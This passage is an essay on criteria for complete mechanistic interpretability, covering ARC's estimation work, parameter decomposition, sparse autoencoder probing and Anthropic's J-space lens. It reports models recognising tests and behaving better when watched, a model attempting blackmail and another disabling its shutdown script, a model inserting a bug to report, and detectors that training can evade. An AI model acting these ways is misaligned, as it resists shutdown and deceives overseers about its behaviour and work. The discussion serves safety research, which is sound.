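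The second difference is that surprise accounting sets a target for a full explanation. A statistician who has found a short description usually can't tell whether a shorter one exists. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. The idea is that training had to make the model unusual to give it high accuracy, and a full explanation should need no more coincidences than training introduced. The number of bits of optimisation is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

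That limit rules out brute force for the small transformer. A right answer among 64 possible ones carries 6 bits of surprise, so checking all 16,777,216 inputs would involve about 100 million bits, while the transformer's 8,192 weights take up only about 262,000 bits at 32 bits each. A lookup table is still acceptable when nothing shorter exists, as may be the case for a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

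### How large a network ARC can explain

*AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC released as test cases for anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. The family it has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest. With two numbers, that means the position of the smaller one. ARC's smallest example has ten parameters and two neurons, $p$ and $q$. A handmade version that never makes mistakes shows what it does. After the first number, $x_0$, the neurons hold

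$$p = \text{ReLU}(x_0), \quad q = \text{ReLU}(-x_0)$$

and after the second number, $x_1$, they hold

$$p' = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - p + q), \quad q' = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + p - q)$$

Since $p - q$ is always $x_0$, the network has computed $x_1 - x_0$. It stores the difference in $p'$ if it is positive and its absolute value in $q'$ if it is negative. For 3 and 5, $p'$ is 2 and $q'$ is 0, and the network's output is that the first number is smaller.

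The trained network does nearly the same thing, but weights the two numbers slightly differently. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each region the difference between the network's two scores has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$. In four regions, it is enough to know which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in $2^{11}$. This predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

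ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. The total, about 40 bits, is plausibly the amount of optimisation needed in training, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach soon fails. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second largest of three numbers and relies on approximate symmetries. The next network ARC has studied seriously has 432 parameters, finds the second largest of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time.

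ARC found recognisable features in the 432-parameter network. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Others track the largest number with a different entry excluded, which helps because when the excluded entry is the largest, the result is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16. Most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade network, and the errors from the approximations accumulate. In many interpretability papers, these features would count as a success. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

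One commenter on a later ARC post claims to have computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the claim is hard to assess. The computed accuracy matches an estimate from random sampling to six decimal places, which is odd because the sampling error would normally be larger than that.

### Competing with random sampling

Counting bits of surprise is awkward, and ARC now mostly uses a simpler test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

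In the formal version, an estimator $G$ receives the network's parameters $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$, which may not be much longer than $\theta$. The explanation could cheat by simply stating the average, so the network $M_\theta$ also takes a second input $c$, the context, which changes the question. $G$ has to do well on average over random contexts that the explanation could not anticipate:

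$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

The right side is the error that sampling would have. $G$ may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must be mechanistic, meaning it computes its answer from the network's structure.

Suppose the network takes $n$ binary inputs and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator may use those results only for those 100 inputs, so its estimate must be $100/2^n$, which is almost 0 for large $n$, unless we supply a reason why the network should behave the same way on the other inputs.

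ARC uses an imagined circuit with 100 binary inputs to show how such an estimator could compete with sampling. A rough argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the circuit's average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates share an input, as in the example with $x_2$, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list those inputs, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases.

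Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a disaster happens exactly when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$. An estimator that uses this structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, while waiting to see the disaster itself would take about $10^{18}$. ARC cares about the problem because it wants developers to be able to train a model against catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to appear in any test.

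*Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. An advantage of this definition is that two researchers who disagree about an explanation could measure its error with the estimator, without having to understand the explanation or agree on what a feature is. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be about as large as the networks themselves, and perhaps as hard for people to read. For instance, an explanation of a chess program would never state that the program was not trying to win. The estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation has to make sense to its audience, so for them this would not be an explanation.

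A more serious weakness is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The definition of completeness depends on that word, because ordinary sampling meets every other condition. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research, but outsiders can't check them. Results that clearly beat sampling are easier to accept, since a method that is more accurate with the same compute has probably used something about the network that sampling ignores.

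The basic principle is also only a claim that a good explanation exists. In ARC's second version, a program must find the explanation while the network trains, in about the time training takes. Without a requirement like this, the principle could be true but of no practical use.

### Results on networks that have learned nothing

ARC's clearest success is with untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, variances and correlations, through to the output.

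We can try a simple version by hand with two first-layer neurons, each receiving an input that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU step, each has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds the first output to −0.5 times the second. Its input has a mean of about 0.20 and, if we assume the two neurons are independent, a variance of about 0.43. If we also treat this input as a bell curve, the neuron's average output after ReLU should be about 0.37. The true average for independent neurons is about 0.32. The estimate is off because the sum of only two such values isn't much like a bell curve. With hundreds of neurons the approximation is much better, and the researchers improve it further by tracking statistics called cumulants, which measure how several neurons vary together and how far their distribution is from a bell curve.

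ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for networks of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, its best method needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes that the nonlinear steps are polynomials and that the required error is small. In experiments with ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a wide range of compute budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations. They sometimes estimated the probability of a rare output to within 30% when the output was 100 times too rare to be likely to appear in sampling with a similar compute budget. But they often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for real hardware.

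Depth is a problem for this method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if they track cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each, the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$. With 4 layers of 256 neurons, each extra order would divide this expression by 64, but with 32 layers it would divide it by only 8. In 2026 ARC set up a contest to find better methods for deep networks, and acknowledged that its own methods break down as depth grows. The phase that opened in June used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

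These results are progress on estimation, but we can learn little from them yet about explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several similar problems and notes that none of them requires an explanation $\pi$, because random objects have no structure to point out. Explanations are needed only after training. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, handling each change that training makes, would be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

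Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC as executive director in 2026, and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He describes the research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so a procedure like training could find explanations, not just networks. He thinks the second is less likely than not to be true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments, ARC says that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

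### A former researcher's objections

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a critique by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 because he no longer thought its plan would work. He doubts that everything has a short explanation, even in mathematics. His example is the Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why this should be true.

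His main worry is about facts a network has learned from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history and the training data, so within the network this is just a memorised fact. An explanation should presumably accept it without explaining it further. But if researchers accept too many facts this way, they could also accept that a model behaves well in tests, when it might be doing so because it detects that it is being tested. They need a way to distinguish the facts that need no further explanation from those that do.

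A search for explanations could also waste effort on theories the model doesn't use. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be shorter, so the search might end up rediscovering Newton's theory. ARC answered that an explanation only has to include what the model knows. The critic doesn't see how to define what a model knows, especially for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number, where it's odd to speak of knowledge at all. Models also use outside tools, so explaining why one writes correct programs might require explaining why the Python interpreter works.

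One reply was that training already solves a version of this problem. Training reduces a language model's error, and the model ends up with a sensible mixture of facts it memorises and facts it derives from general rules, though nobody specifies which should be which. If researchers find the right measure of explanation quality, optimising it should produce the same mixture. The critic answered that training only has to produce good predictions, while an explanation must also reveal deception, even if mentioning the deception doesn't help predict the model's behaviour in training.

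After discussing the objection with colleagues, one ARC staff member agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid learned facts, but thought the problem would become more concrete once researchers had a working notion of explanation. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied that it now had answers that were much clearer, or "at least much bolder". *Returning to ARC* includes among ARC's goals a way to separate what a model has learned about its environment from the machinery that uses it. That is the right goal if the critic is correct, but ARC has not yet achieved it. The success with random networks doesn't address his objection, since those networks haven't learned any facts.

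### Dividing up all the weights

Parameter decomposition is a more direct attempt to leave nothing out. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey, introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The method divides a network's weights into components $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that meet three conditions. They add up to the original weights:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

On any given input, the network should behave almost the same when it runs on only a few of its components. Each component should also be simple, which roughly means that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads from a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.

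Consider a network with only four weights, which multiplies its input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the right have rank one. If the input is (1, 1), the first gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so the network needs only the first. If the input is (1, −1), it needs only the second. We could also split $W$ into its two columns or its four weights, or leave it whole. The table shows the total rank of the components the network needs for each input, which is a crude measure of description length.

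| How we divide $W$ | Inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The two matrices above | 1 | 2 |
| Two columns | 2 | 1 |
| Four separate weights | 4 | 2 |
| One piece | 2 | 2 |

The conditions rule out both trivial answers. A single component containing the whole network is too complicated, and making each weight its own component requires too many components at once. But the best division depends on the inputs, even when the weights stay the same. Even if the pieces add up exactly to the network's weights, decomposing it using the wrong inputs will find the wrong mechanisms.

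Sharkey argues that with this method no mechanism can be missing, because every weight belongs to some component. This improves on sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors may hide mechanisms. But the components can add up to the whole network without anyone understanding them all. A researcher who understands one of two attention heads in the small transformer can put the other head's 4,096 weights into a component called "the rest". If the network needs that component on ordinary inputs, the other two conditions will penalise it for being large and complicated. If it matters only on rare inputs that the researcher never tried, those conditions won't penalise it. The weights for a backup head, or for a hidden response to a secret phrase, would then be included in the total, but nobody would know what they did. So a mechanism may be missing from the explanation even though its weights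 are in the inventory. Somebody still has to work out what each component computes, even if it is small and simple.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. It separated features in superposition and found mechanisms spread over two layers, but it needed a lot of computation, partly because every component was as large as the original network. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a version that needs less computation because each component is a rank-one piece of one matrix. It also has a stricter test for unneeded components. Rather than only deleting them, it scales each by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the output should stay the same. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith then adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected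 two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads, and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. These results are promising, but a few recognisable components are far from a description of all the model's weights.

### What each criterion counts as left over

The small transformer has a backup head that stays idle unless somebody disables the main one. Suppose an explanation covers the main head perfectly but never mentions the backup.

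| Criterion | What counts as left over | Would the idle backup head count? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | Differences between circuit and network after both lose the same parts | Yes |
| Causal scrubbing | Performance lost when irrelevant activations are swapped | No |
| Learned dictionaries | Activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct | No, since an idle head adds nothing to them |
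| Compact proofs | The gap between proven and true accuracy | No, once the proof shows that the head stays idle |
| Surprise accounting | Bits of surprise beyond those that training put in | No, if accuracy is what needs explaining |
| Matching sampling | Error beyond that of sampling at the same cost | Only if some contexts disable the main head |
| Parameter decomposition | Components that nobody has interpreted | Yes |

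ARC's two criteria start from a quantity, such as accuracy, so anything that doesn't affect that quantity is irrelevant by definition. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, so it includes mechanisms even if they never affect an answer. The contexts in the matching sampling principle could reduce this difference. If $c$ specified which heads to disable, an estimator using an explanation that omitted the backup would predict failure when the network would still find the largest number. Researchers would have to choose which kinds of damage to include in the contexts before looking for the explanation.

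## Is a complete explanation needed?

The criteria so far compare an explanation with the network it describes, or with a quantity such as accuracy. Another way to judge an explanation is by whether anyone can do something useful with it. For instance, a company that wants to detect dangerous requests may not care whether its detector matches the network's internal workings, as long as it catches those requests.

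### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that they could compare it fairly with other methods. They chose to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request.

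The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The other classifier could use only a few items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained both on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

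Even on the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. No single dictionary item could properly separate even the training examples. With about 20 items, the classifier fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score (1 is perfect) by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048, more than 25 times as much, on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed, so a researcher who tested it only on familiar prompts would have thought it had lost almost nothing.

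The researchers could not tell what had gone wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have performed badly. Or the dictionary may have lacked the right items. It did help reveal a flaw in the training data. An item for question marks distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

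One task is weak evidence about a method with many possible uses, but other teams had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at spotting misleading patterns in data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. The DeepMind team made autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Sharkey thinks the DeepMind study triggered the field's crisis.

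### Judging research by what it can do

By December 2025 the team had turned this experience into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

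Their main argument is that it is easy to do research that feels like progress but isn't. They spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody knew what reducing it would let them do. They think they learned far more from the practical tasks.

Their leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, the rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The team showed that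 the 0% rate was partly due to the model recognising the tests, even though they understood very little of how the model worked.

Sometimes it isn't necessary to look inside the network. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The reasoning the model wrote before acting suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

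A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Another test is to predict how a model will respond to a change in its prompt or activations. Nanda and colleagues think researchers should also use tests like these to evaluate ambitious research, instead of measuring approximation error.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third cited Kuhn's remark that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute, and took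 success on such tasks as proof that a field has become paradigmatic. But Kuhn's condition requires practitioners to agree on which problems are acute, and interpretability researchers don't yet agree.

### Are networks too complex to explain?

Nanda and colleagues allow that full explanations might be possible with more time. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should not expect to find them. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly interacting parts produce patterns that no small group of parts would show. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

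They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. This isn't always true, since the small transformer uses 8,192 weights to do roughly what one line of ordinary code can do. But the argument is plausible for language, because decades of attempts to write down the rules produced nothing comparable to a trained model. It counts only against short explanations, and ARC doesn't expect its own to be short.

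Their most important point is that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, which are often where the danger is. They give the example of a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of intensive research, the team found a group of components that seemed to perform one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

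Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. They report that this has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. But a pattern that corresponds to honesty is a summary too, and can miss unusual cases. The comparison with the weather is also limited, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its circumstances looked like a test, whereas measuring a storm does not change its course.

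### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's research on sparse transformers, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a new kind of system.

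Gao argues that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can use causal scrubbing, or they can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts and measure how much the network's performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests, which they can make stricter over time.

He sees clear progress since 2022, when a circuit for sentences about Mary and John had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. His team's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity have about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general text, not just over examples of the task. But neurons picked at random from the team's specially trained models are much harder to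 understand than those in the published circuits. He concedes that fully understanding a network may be impossible.

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a different kind of ambitious target. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wants a kind of brain scan that would have a high chance of finding a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and other faults. He expected interpretability to reach this level within 5 to 10 years on its current course, and worried that powerful AI would come first.

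This target doesn't require a complete explanation. Amodei wrote that his company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, it had found at most 3%. A scan could still detect most problems if they happened to involve features that are easy to find, but nobody can calculate the share it detects without knowing how many problems there are. In the experiment Amodei cites, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. The experiment is better evidence about detecting planted faults than about detecting faults that arise by themselves.

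### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because developers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they don't understand. This is the best argument for seeking a nearly complete explanation. One good example is enough to show that a model has a problem, whatever researchers have overlooked elsewhere in the network, but ruling the problem out requires knowing that nothing they overlooked could cause it.

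Success on a proxy task doesn't supply that knowledge. Suppose a method finds 95 of 100 hidden goals that researchers planted, and never raises a false alarm. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal applies the method and finds nothing. If the method is as good at finding natural goals as planted ones, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it would find only a fifth of natural goals, the chance is still about 8%. How much the result should reassure the developer therefore depends on the detection rate for natural goals, which the experiment did not measure.

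Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that openly write "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had a similar problem. According to Lindsey, several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail. A team that had judged the directions only by what the model said about tests might have picked one of these and concluded that the model was safe.

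A proxy can also stop working because people rely on it. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that training a model until a detector stops reporting deceptive thoughts may produce a model whose deceptive thoughts the detector misses. The commenter thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

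Pragmatists reply that no available method can rule out such behaviour either. Dictionaries reconstruct a network's activations with errors, backup components make the results of ablation experiments misleading, and worst-case proofs give no useful guarantees about a whole language model. In practice, developers have to choose between a detector that catches some problems and no detector, so they are better off with a partial explanation than with none.

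This reply is convincing about what most researchers should do now, especially if powerful systems are only a few years away. But it doesn't lower the standard of evidence for a claim that a model is safe. If no method can rule out a dangerous behaviour, developers should add safeguards that don't depend on the explanation being right. The reply also doesn't show that ambitious research will fail, and Nanda and colleagues describe such research as one bet among several.

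### What laboratories claimed in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a good picture of how Anthropic uses interpretability. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. If the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly, the final activations at that position and later ones change too. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

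$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has a corresponding direction in activation space, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of these directions.

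For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then tested 90 questions like this one. First they found each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

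| What they swapped for another concept | How often the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

So a small part of the activation has most of the effect on these answers. The finding is informative but clearly partial. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, and the main swap failed in 39% of cases. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token.

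Gurnee and colleagues also tested what the J-space leaves out. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the J-space's most active directions, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

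The researchers also applied the lens to safety audits. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In another, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model fails to find a bug in some software and inserts one of its own to report. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupts it with a question, then tested its honesty without interrupting it.

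| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on a complete explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test was one reason why Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail | Attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs when researchers ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" | No |
| Opus 4.6 represented its invented bug as fake | "Fake" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything suggesting deception | No |
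| Haiku 4.5 became more honest because training changed its J-space | A dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and returned to 0.22 when researchers ablated ethics-related directions | No, though on a second test ablation reversed only part of the improvement |
| All misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space | None, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not claim this | Yes |

The first three claims are about something the researchers found, so an undiscovered mechanism elsewhere would not refute them. The fourth would let a developer treat a reading that shows no problems as evidence of safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if the model has practised it enough, as the model's fluent Spanish did.

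The blackmail result also shows how little a test without failures can prove. The model attempted no blackmail in the 180 normal runs, which would put the true rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent samples of everything the model will encounter. But they came from six prompts, and the rate was 7% once the researchers removed the signs of a test. Even then the model usually refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

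Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that they searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour and found some awareness of being evaluated. This too is a claim that something exists, and they could make it without explaining the model.

### Complete for a stated question

A middle position is that an explanation can be complete for a particular question, much as Craver and Kaplan hold that a question determines which details are relevant. On this view, a researcher only has to know the details of a network that could change the answer.

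A commenter on Gao's post argued that even answering one question perfectly is out of reach, because a researcher has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer, and that seems to require examining all of it. The commenter is right that the researcher can't ignore the rest of the network, but it may be enough to limit how much the rest can affect the answer, without explaining how the rest works.

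For example, we can ask whether the small transformer always gives the right answer when the largest number exceeds each of the others by at least 3. This question specifies the inputs (14,303,524 of the 16,777,216 possible ones, or 85%), the precision (only the highest-scoring answer matters), and the conditions (the network is intact).

Suppose the explanation is that the main head's attention score rises by 0.5 for each step in size, and that the final matrix gives each number's answer 10 points times that number's share of the blend. The hardest inputs in the question are those like 39, 39, 39 and 42, where the other three numbers are equal and exactly 3 smaller. The head's share for 42 is then

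$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.60$$

so 42 gets about 6 points and 39 gets about 4. The right answer is therefore always ahead by about 2 points or more, as far as the explained parts are concerned.

The network also has a second, unexplained head. Its output is a weighted average of vectors from the inputs, so its effect on the gap between two answers is greatest when it attends to a single number. The researcher can find the largest possible effect by checking 64 numbers, and do the same for the last number's direct contribution to the scores. If all the unexplained parts together can never change the gap by more than 1.5 points, the explanation is complete for this question, even though nobody knows what the second head is for. If they can change it by 3 points, the explanation is incomplete, and the researcher knows which parts to study next.

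The same explanation may be incomplete for a slightly different question. If the largest number exceeds the others by only 2, as in 40, 40, 40 and 42, the explained parts give 42 about 4.8 points and 40 about 5.2, so they can't guarantee the right answer. If an engineer asks what disabling the main head would do, the researcher has to find out what the second head does.
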